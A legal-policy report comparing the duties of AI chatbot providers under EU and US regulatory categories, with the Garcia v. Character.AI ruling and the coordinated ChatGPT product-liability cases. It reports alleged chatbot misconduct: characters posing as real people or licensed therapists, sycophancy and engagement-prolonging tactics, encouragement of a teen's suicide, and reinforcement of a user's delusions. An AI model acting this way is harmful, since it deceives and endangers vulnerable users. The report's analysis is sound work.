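# How legal categories determine what providers of AI chatbots must do

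## What a legal category does, and the eight duties compared here

An AI chatbot is a computer system that converses with people in natural language. People can use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for a wide range of tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, keep up a social or emotional relationship with the user. Other chatbots do one job, such as tutoring or therapy-style support. The company that offers a chatbot to the public is its provider, though some US state laws use the word "operator".

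Much of what a chatbot provider owes its users depends on the chatbot's regulatory category, a class of products or services that is defined in law and carries a fixed set of duties. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a single law that covers everything a provider owes. Some categories, such as medical devices, are decades old, but US legislators are quickly adding new ones. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a US research organisation, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Sixteen states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

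### How a category works

A legal category works in three steps. A fact about the product, called the trigger, places it in the category. The provider then takes on the category's duties. Finally, a regulator, a state attorney general or an injured person who sues has to enforce those duties.

ChatGPT went through the first two steps in the EU in 2026. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has a strictest tier for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August the Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier as a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Besides having enough users, ChatGPT had to be a search engine, which the Act defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation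 Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT came to fit this definition because OpenAI built web search into it.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with the designation. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. The Commission supervises compliance, and a provider that fails to comply could be fined up to 6% of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

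The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually cited as SB 243, lets a person injured by a violation sue the provider for a court order and for damages of the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Gluck and Fryc (2026) found in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, a comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, that most chatbot bills instead rely on state attorneys general and civil penalties, and that a sizeable minority add private lawsuits. The choice of enforcer affects timing, because a regulator can demand a risk assessment before anyone is harmed, whereas a plaintiff under the California law can sue only after being injured.

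### What puts a chatbot in a category

Legislators have tried many triggers. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) identified eleven ways that bills from early 2026 define a chatbot, a companion chatbot or a mental-health chatbot. Most of the cases relevant here involve five kinds of trigger.

Providers have more control over their own claims than over any other trigger. If a company advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regard it as a medical device, because the agency looks to intended use. The same software sold as an interactive diary may not count as one. A proposed federal law on companion chatbots, the GUARD Act, similarly depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship. The weakness of this approach is that a provider can sometimes leave a category by changing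 only its advertising. But claims are rarely the whole test. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of a chatbot for stroke survivors under EU law, notes that context counts alongside intended use and marketing.

Providers also control design features, but changing them has greater drawbacks. For example, a chatbot might remember a user's divorce and ask about it, unprompted, the next evening. Whether New York's companion law applies depends on behaviour of this kind, while California's depends on what the chatbot is capable of, however its provider sells it. A provider could avoid being covered by removing the memory, but memory also helps an assistant with a long work project.

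A provider can influence how people use its chatbot but can't fully control it. Someone may start using an office assistant for therapy every night, with no change to its code. Illinois's law addresses AI that someone uses to deliver therapy, and does not separately define a chatbot. A provider can train its model to decline such conversations, or monitor for them, but some users will persist.

A provider partly controls what a reasonable user would believe, because it chooses the chatbot's name, tone and disclaimers, but a court judges the impression they leave. Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana would cover a system that talks like a therapist and leads the user reasonably to believe that it is providing mental-health treatment. A clear example is a character with "Dr" in its name that asks about symptoms. SB 243 uses a similar test more narrowly, to determine whether the provider of a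 chatbot already in the category must tell adult users that they are talking to a machine.

A provider can't easily control how many users it has without turning customers away. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold. Bills in Utah and Nebraska set a lower threshold of one million monthly users and combine it with two other criteria, human-like responses and likely use by minors. The number of users is a fair guide to how many people a bad design could hurt, but not to whether the design is bad. A manipulative companion app with 50,000 users would fall below both thresholds.

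### Alignment and the eight duties

Alignment means that an AI system uses its abilities as people intend and in keeping with their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, adds that these people may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This comparison focuses on users and the public, whose interests can diverge from those of a provider that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot.

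A user's interests can also differ from what the user wants in the moment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to quit. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning may be doing something similar.

The law can place duties on the company that provides a chatbot, but it cannot order the model itself to have good values. Some of those duties make the chatbot more likely to behave well. The eight duties below are this report's own standard for comparison, and no legislature has adopted them as a set.

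1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence. The provider must make clear that the user is talking to a machine and must not pass it off as qualified when it is not. People cannot look after their own interests if they are wrong about who is advising them. *Reaching the last mile?* cites a count from September 2024 of 1,055 customised health chatbots, of which 59% posed as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Nurse". None had approval from the medical-device regulators of the EU, the United States or Australia.

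2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence. The provider must not build the chatbot to exploit people's psychology so that they stay or pay. This duty goes to the centre of alignment, because a system that its maker has tuned for time spent is pursuing a goal that may run against the user's. JCOTS lists several suspect features, among them sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of truth), follow-up questions that prolong a chat, and expressions of sadness when the user tries to leave. In one experiment that it describes, with a representative sample of 3,000 people, those who received uncritical affirmation from an AI afterwards found dealing with humans more of an effort. JCOTS also cautions that little evidence yet establishes cause and effect across whole populations.

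3. Testing before release. The provider, or better an outside body, must examine how the chatbot behaves before the public uses it. Developers cannot predict what a model will answer, so testing is the main way to discover misaligned behaviour before it reaches anyone. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

4. Monitoring and incident reports after release. The provider must watch for harm in real use and report it. Some misalignment appears only there: research that JCOTS reviewed suggests that very long conversations can cause built-in safeguards to fail, and a short laboratory test would miss this. The content of the reports matters too. From July 2027 California will require an annual count of the crisis referrals that each provider's chatbot has issued, along with its protocols, which will show how often the safeguard operated but not whether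 it helped.

5. Change control. The provider must assess the chatbot again when it alters the product, for instance by updating the underlying model. Without such a duty, the chatbot that passed the tests and the chatbot that people are using may share little beyond a name. JCOTS describes users who suffered grief and distress when an update changed a chatbot's persona.

6. Crisis response. The provider must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and answering them. An agreeable manner that is harmless in most conversations can fail the user badly in this one. Researchers who examined more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 users found that chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of the cases in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. All 19 had reported severe psychological harm, so the rates cannot stand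 for ordinary use. They do show how a conversation can go once it has gone wrong.

7. Liability and remedy. People whom the chatbot harms must be able to obtain compensation, or an order that the provider change its conduct. Liability gives the company a financial reason to prevent injuries whose cost would otherwise fall on users and their families.

8. Continuity and access. The provider must not withdraw the chatbot abruptly from people who rely on it, and people with disabilities must be able to use it. A product that encourages reliance and then disappears has not served its user's interests, however kind its conversation was. Knox and colleagues count vulnerability to a product's shutdown among the harmful traits of AI companions. They also include the absence of any natural end to the relationship, so it would be a mistake to read this duty as a demand that every companion run for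 ever. Both of their claims are hypotheses that await testing.

Liability takes two main forms. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, they must show instead that a defect in the product caused the harm, and the provider is liable even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability is therefore usually easier to prove for someone without access to the company's internal information, but it generally applies only to products, and providers can dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

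The eight duties overlap only partly with what legislators have proposed and enacted. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts bills and enacted laws by nineteen kinds of provision, including disclosure, testing, independent audits, responses to self-harm and limits on features that prolong use. It also covers age checks and data protection, which the list of eight leaves out because they raise separate problems of access and privacy. The tracker has no column for change control or continuity. If providers owe those two duties at all, the duties more likely come from an older legal category than from a new chatbot statute.

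### Why chatbots fit badly into categories

Most regulated products have a main use, but people use the same chatbot for many purposes. A student may ask for help with an essay, have the chatbot continue a fantasy story, describe a rash, and then talk about a break-up. One model produces all the answers, often in a single conversation, and nothing visible marks the change from tutoring to entertainment, health advice or companionship.

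Surveys confirm that people use chatbots for many purposes. In February 2026, 42% of US adults had used them to search for information, 25% for fun or entertainment, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Younger people report more personal use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

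Much of this companionship takes place on products that are not marketed as companions. JCOTS cites a UK government study in which only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. It also describes a six-month study of "relational drift", in which people who began using a chatbot for a task gradually developed a more intimate relationship with it. JCOTS concludes from such findings that a policy distinction between companion chatbots and chatbots that people happen to use as companions is not meaningful.

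The commission's own evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. In one study of simulated adolescent mental-health emergencies, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so only 22.2% of the time. A legal category for companions would therefore cover some of the worst performers, though it would miss most of the relevant use if it included only chatbots marketed as companions.

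Exceptions in the statutes raise the same difficulty. Many bills exempt customer-service bots, but a bot on a shop's website may also answer general questions and make conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many proposals do not say whether the product's primary purpose determines if it is exempt. The EU has a similar problem at a much larger scale with ChatGPT, which entered its new category as a search engine although most people know it as a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission has not yet decided whether it does.

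### The model and the product

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an answer. A product is the app a company builds around a model, with its own instructions, memory, persona, filters and advertising. A homework helper, a flirtatious character and a therapy app can all use the same model, even if they come from different companies.

Lawmakers can regulate either the product or the model. California's companion law applies to the product, because its duties fall on whoever makes the companion platform available to users in the state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

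Rules for models address a fault before it spreads to every app built on the model. But the developer may not know that a customer has turned the model into a virtual girlfriend that remembers users' secrets. Rules for products cover such choices, but a product's maker may not control the model it uses. A small company that rents its model from a larger one can write a crisis protocol and test its app thoroughly, then find that the supplier has replaced the model.

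## Character.AI as entertainment: the Garcia lawsuit

Providers usually try to stay out of regulatory categories, but they often want their products to count as entertainment. Novelists, film studios and game designers have few legal obligations. In the United States, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech also limits how far legislators and courts can hold them responsible for the effects of their work. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied on that protection when a mother sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son.

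### The facts alleged

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, who may be fictional people, celebrities or users' own inventions. Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, began using it in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked with a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist.

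Over the following months Sewell withdrew to his room, left his school basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked one of the characters what she would say if he came home to her right then. The character encouraged him to do so, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

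His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The account above is her version of events, as Judge Anne Conway summarised it in an order that Garcia later submitted to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). No court tested it at trial. The company responded publicly by pointing to its safety features, including suicide-prevention resources announced on the day Garcia sued (Payne, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, 2025).

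### The company's defence

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because the characters' words are speech and users have a right to receive it. According to Futurism, the company claimed this protection in its motion even for "speech allegedly resulting in suicide".

The argument depended largely on a comparison with video games. Character Technologies likened its chatbots to non-player characters, the figures in a game that software controls. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. The Court held that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Lower courts had already refused to treat the content of games as a defective product, including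 in a case where a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

The company also argued that its app is a service. In Florida, strict liability applies only to products, so this argument could defeat Garcia's strict-liability claims even if the free-speech defence failed.

### Judge Conway's order

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She first decided that the company could rely on its users' rights, although people can normally assert only their own. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men.

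The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and Conway found its argument incomplete. The company had asserted that chatbots resemble video games but had not explained how they share the features that led courts to protect games as speech.

Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out a human decision when a company designs it to remove posts expressing a particular view. She wondered whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company instead asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool work out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and wrote that at this stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech.

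She therefore did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, though some headlines suggested she had. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt". The law-review article *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the decision also left the law in an odd position, because the company could assert a right to receive chatbot output as speech even though the court would not yet call that output speech.

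In deciding whether Character.AI was a product or a service, Conway held that it is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects she identified included the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, but they may treat the thing that delivers them as one. Conway followed the reasoning of a Florida court, which had ruled that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product when an injured man blamed the app for distracting a driver.

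The ordinary negligence claim survived too. Conway reasoned that the company owed a duty to take precautions because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged in her complaint that Google contributed technology and essential computing services. Payne reported that Google told the Associated Press it had not designed or managed any part of the app. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

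### No trial and no appeal

Conway made all of these rulings on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to a valid claim. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

A defendant cannot automatically appeal such a ruling, so Character Technologies asked Conway to certify the speech question for immediate review. She declined to read briefs from outside groups on this request (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025), and in July 2025 she denied it. *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (MLex, 2025) reports that she did so because the lawsuit would go ahead even if the company won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to analyse the family's factual allegations to answer the question.

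The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases as well. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

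### Testing the line between app and expression

A missing age check falls clearly on the app side of Conway's line. A court can identify the fault without reading any conversations, and the provider can fix it without changing what the characters write. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the lack of age gates breaches the state's data-protection law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. Courts have also become more willing to accept age limits online. The Supreme Court has allowed mandatory age checks for pornography sites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, criticise both decisions as harmful to free speech.

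An age check alone would not have kept Sewell out, because he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia would also have needed to show that the company should have set a higher limit or given teenagers a more restricted version. Deciding that would require examining what the characters tend to write.

A character's reply to a suicidal message is much harder to classify as expression or design. Conway listed the characters' remarks about suicide among Garcia's complaints about content, so a claim that the character should have written something else seems to concern expression. But a lawyer could instead claim that the app had no way to recognise a user at risk, pause the story and offer a crisis line. That sounds like a design defect, although it concerns the same message and death.

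Courts will find it harder to separate design from content in a chatbot than on a social network, where users write the posts and the company designs the feed. A chatbot provider's design produces the words, so almost any complaint about a sentence can become a complaint about the training, instructions or filters that led to it. Conway herself wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts took that remark literally, little of what a chatbot says would remain protected.

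One workable way to draw the line might be to ask whether the provider could fix the problem without anyone dictating what views or stories a character may express. A crisis protocol mostly passes this test, since it interrupts the fiction without rewriting it. But it still has to interpret the conversation. Sewell wrote about coming home in his last messages, and a filter that checked only those messages could have classified them as part of the story. To detect the risk, it would have needed the earlier conversations in which, according to Garcia, he confided suicidal thoughts.

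### Objections to the order

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, made the broadest criticism in a brief supporting an immediate appeal. FIRE (2025) argued that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whatever tool is used. It said that developers express themselves through a chatbot by choosing the training material and shaping the model's answers, and that users do so by guiding the conversation with their prompts. It also argued that the defamation suits people are already bringing against AI companies make no sense unless a chatbot's statements are speech.

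In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), legal commentator Clay Calvert made the narrower point that Barrett was discussing whether a platform's moderation reflects a human editorial choice, while the company in *Garcia* was relying on its users' right to receive speech. He therefore thought it odd to look for an editor. He also thought the case was about words, however Garcia's lawyers framed it, and was therefore covered by *Brown*. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court noted that interactive stories are nothing new, since children have long read books in which they choose the next page.

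Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* argues that a language model doesn't mean anything by what it writes. It draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described models as stitching words together by probability without reference to meaning. This may answer FIRE on who is speaking, but it doesn't answer Calvert, because a reader can learn from a text, or be moved by it, whether or not its source had any intention.

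The comparison with games is easier to challenge. A studio can read most of its scripted dialogue before release, and players see the same lines, whereas Character.AI writes new replies for one person and can respond to details of that person's life. Garcia also alleged that Sewell did not understand that the character wasn't real, while people who play a violent game normally know that it is fiction. FIRE compared the chatbot to an actor impersonating a *Game of Thrones* character, but playing a character would not excuse an adult who sent sexual messages to a child. Garcia similarly testified in the Senate that an adult who had sent the messages her son received would be in prison.

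FIRE is more convincing when it describes what could happen if courts decided that chatbot output is not speech. A government might then forbid AI systems to criticise officials, or require them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of a student's history project, and the First Amendment would offer little defence. That is a good reason to prefer the middle position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF maintains that chatbot output often deserves protection, but that suitably tailored laws can still address the harm chatbots cause.

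Under this position, people could still dispute which rules are narrow enough. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails is itself protected editorial judgment. If courts agreed, a law dictating which values providers must train into a model would be hard to defend. A duty to test the model and report incidents would probably be easier to defend, because providers would still decide how their characters speak.

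### The speech question in 2026

Courts had not definitively answered the question by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review. It has come up again in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

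Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. The judge reasoned that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech. A sycophantic chatbot also reflects its user, but the reasoning may not apply to it, because a chatbot writes its own sentences while a feed selects posts that other people wrote.

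### What entertainment law requires

Entertainment does carry some duties. Most of them concern what a work contains and how a company sells it.

In the United States, an industry body assigns age ratings to video games, and app stores rate apps largely from developers' answers to a questionnaire. Federal law does not require these ratings, though some EU countries, including Germany, give game ratings legal force. A rating describes the violence, sex or language a buyer can expect. This works well for a finished film but less well for a chatbot, because a chatbot's content depends partly on what the user types.

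General laws on obscenity and the protection of children also apply to entertainers. Florida prohibits simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer who the sender should know is under 16. Conway let Garcia's claim under this law proceed, mainly because neither side had argued in any detail whether the law covers text conversations.

Advertising and consumer law prohibit deception. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that others claimed to be mental-health professionals. Conway found these allegations specific enough. She noted that Garcia had never directly alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, but the claim survived because he allegedly believed the characters were real.

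A fiction disclaimer, such as the notice in a novel that its characters are invented, is usually voluntary, and publishers use it mainly to avoid defamation claims. A disclaimer is less useful to a chatbot's users if the character denies it whenever they ask. A law that makes such notices compulsory may be challenged in court. Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade association NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires websites to display state-written warnings, and called the requirement forced speech.

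The table compares these rules with the eight duties. "Partly" means that the law covers only some situations.

| Duty | Does entertainment law supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Partly. Providers must not deceive users, but need not volunteer that a character is an AI. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | No. Makers may generally make their work as absorbing as they can. |
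| 3. Testing before release | No. A rating classifies content and does not examine how a chatbot behaves. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | No. |
| 5. Change control | No. New content may need a new rating, but nobody has to reassess behaviour. |
| 6. Crisis response | No. |
| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. People can sue over deception, but rarely over the effect of a story. |
| 8. Continuity and access | No. A publisher may close a game, and accessibility duties mostly come from other laws. |

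### What the category protects

The score is low partly because of a deliberate choice to leave artists and audiences alone. An adult may want a villain who makes convincing threats, an unfair satire of a president, or a love story that ends in death. A chatbot that had to promote its user's well-being in every line could not provide any of these. In a 1997 case that FIRE cites, a federal court in Texas raised a similar concern about music, warning that making record companies police their recordings would leave only the blandest music on sale.

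Adults also have a right to entertainment that is bad for them. Someone who spends every evening in a romance with a fictional queen may be making a poor choice, but it is theirs to make if they know she isn't real. The case for leaving users alone is weaker when the user is a child or believes the character is real, and Garcia alleged both. It is also weaker when the conversation turns from the story to the user's own life. That may be why California's companion law exempts a video-game character only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health.

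## ChatGPT as a consumer product: the coordinated lawsuits and the New Jersey bill

The people suing OpenAI want courts to treat ChatGPT as a consumer product so that strict liability applies. Judge Conway let such a claim proceed against Character.AI in *Garcia*, but the parties settled before the plaintiff had to prove a defect. Dozens of plaintiffs in California are now making similar claims, and a New Jersey bill would make chatbots products by statute.

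### How courts identify a defect

The ChatGPT cases concern an alleged design defect, because the plaintiffs object to how OpenAI built the chatbot for everyone. A design defect affects every unit of a product, as when every ladder of one model tips over, rather than a single unit, such as one ladder that left the factory with a cracked rung.

California courts use two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction vehicle.

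Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors rely on everyday experience and don't need an expert to tell them, for example, that a car should not explode at a red light. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to situations that ordinary people know well enough to have such expectations.

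Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger is against the feasibility and cost of a safer design and anything useful it would lose. In California, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states leave the burden of proof with the plaintiff, who must identify a feasible safer design.

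A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn people about a danger. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff in California must show that the company knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge of the time.

### Applying the tests to a delusion

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court and claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Courthouse News, the estate describes a world full of conspiracies and attempts on Soelberg's life, in which he was "a warrior with divine purpose". These allegations have not gone to trial, but they show how each test might work.

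Under the consumer-expectations test, the estate could argue that nobody expects a mass-market assistant to tell a frightened man that people really are plotting against him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on this test in their own case against OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that most people don't have a settled idea of how a language model should answer someone with psychosis. If a judge agreed, the jury would have to use the risk-benefit test and hear from experts.

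Under the risk-benefit test, the jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could have protected Soelberg without doing too much harm to users whose fears are justified. OpenAI could train the model to question claims of persecution, limit very long sessions, or stop the chatbot's memory from carrying a delusion into the next day's conversation. But a woman whose former partner has hidden a tracker in her car also sounds as if she is describing a plot. If the chatbot treated her account as a symptom, it would fail to help her with a real threat.

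Another difficulty is that nobody wrote the offending sentences into the program. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who has written that developers do not know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. The article suggests that standard arguments about defects and feasible alternatives may therefore not fit chatbots.

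This difficulty seems manageable. A plaintiff can show that one design is safer than another without explaining how either works internally, much as crash tests can compare two cars. An expert could send the same messages to two versions of a model many times and count how often each endorses the delusion. OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with a less flattering one in April 2025, which suggests that alternative designs can be available.

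A warning might have told users that ChatGPT can reinforce false beliefs, especially in long conversations. To succeed on a failure-to-warn claim, Soelberg's estate would have to show that OpenAI knew, or could have known, of that particular danger. Judge Richard Seeborg made a related point in April 2026, when he refused to pause the case until state courts had dealt with similar ones. He reasoned that such a claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that knowing about a risk of self-harm may differ from knowing about a risk of harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

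### Proving causation

A plaintiff must also connect the defect to the injury. In California, the defect has to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, but it need not be the only one. For a delusion, the argument has roughly three steps:

- A chatbot's agreement can worsen delusions in some people. Psychiatrists would have to testify about this, and the research is young.
- It did so in this person's case. OpenAI could point to an earlier illness, isolation, drugs or a bereavement as the real cause.
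- A safer design or a warning would probably have changed the outcome.

Chat logs make the second step easier than in most cases of psychological injury, because they record and date every exchange. A lawyer can use them to show, for example, that a user's vague suspicion in March had become a detailed conspiracy theory by June, and whether the user or ChatGPT added each detail. But the logs don't establish whether the user would have reached the same conclusion alone or on an internet forum.

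The third step can defeat a claim about warnings, because people who are already deluded may ignore them. This step is easier to argue when the user was well at the start. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI. His 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, and Habib says the boy would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

A deliberate act can also break the chain of causation, so courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame a company for a suicide or crime that someone else chose to commit, though they make exceptions. OpenAI argued similarly in the Raine case, telling the court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee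 some of them bringing up suicide.

### The coordinated cases in California

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a single judge handle twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from several California counties. The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions before trial while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported it, but Adam Raine's father and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)).

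The proceeding had about two dozen cases in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

Lawyers described the first eight cases in their request for coordination. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). In the other three, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT injured them psychologically.

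All eight claim that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about it. They object to particular features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, persistent efforts to continue the conversation, and round-the-clock availability that can replace human company. Most of these objections correspond to the duty not to cultivate dependence. But to win, a plaintiff has to show that dependence led to an injury, not merely that OpenAI encouraged it.

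OpenAI's main legal defence is that ChatGPT is "a software-based service". If the court agrees, strict liability will probably not apply. Such a ruling would probably not decide the litigation, although The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that it would. The plaintiffs also claim negligence, which can apply to services. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, makes its design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim that OpenAI carelessly performed a task it had taken on.

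Suing for negligence instead carries some risk. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge handling social media cases declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*).

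The function-by-function approach suits a chatbot better. A court could treat ChatGPT's memory or its lack of a crisis protocol as part of a product's design without deciding whether everything ChatGPT writes is a product. But plaintiffs would still face the problem from *Garcia* that a complaint about a chatbot's design is often also a complaint about its words.

As of 1 December 2026, the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI is also arguing in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. In the autumn it asked a federal court there to dismiss three suits over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing as well that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

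### Florida and eight more states

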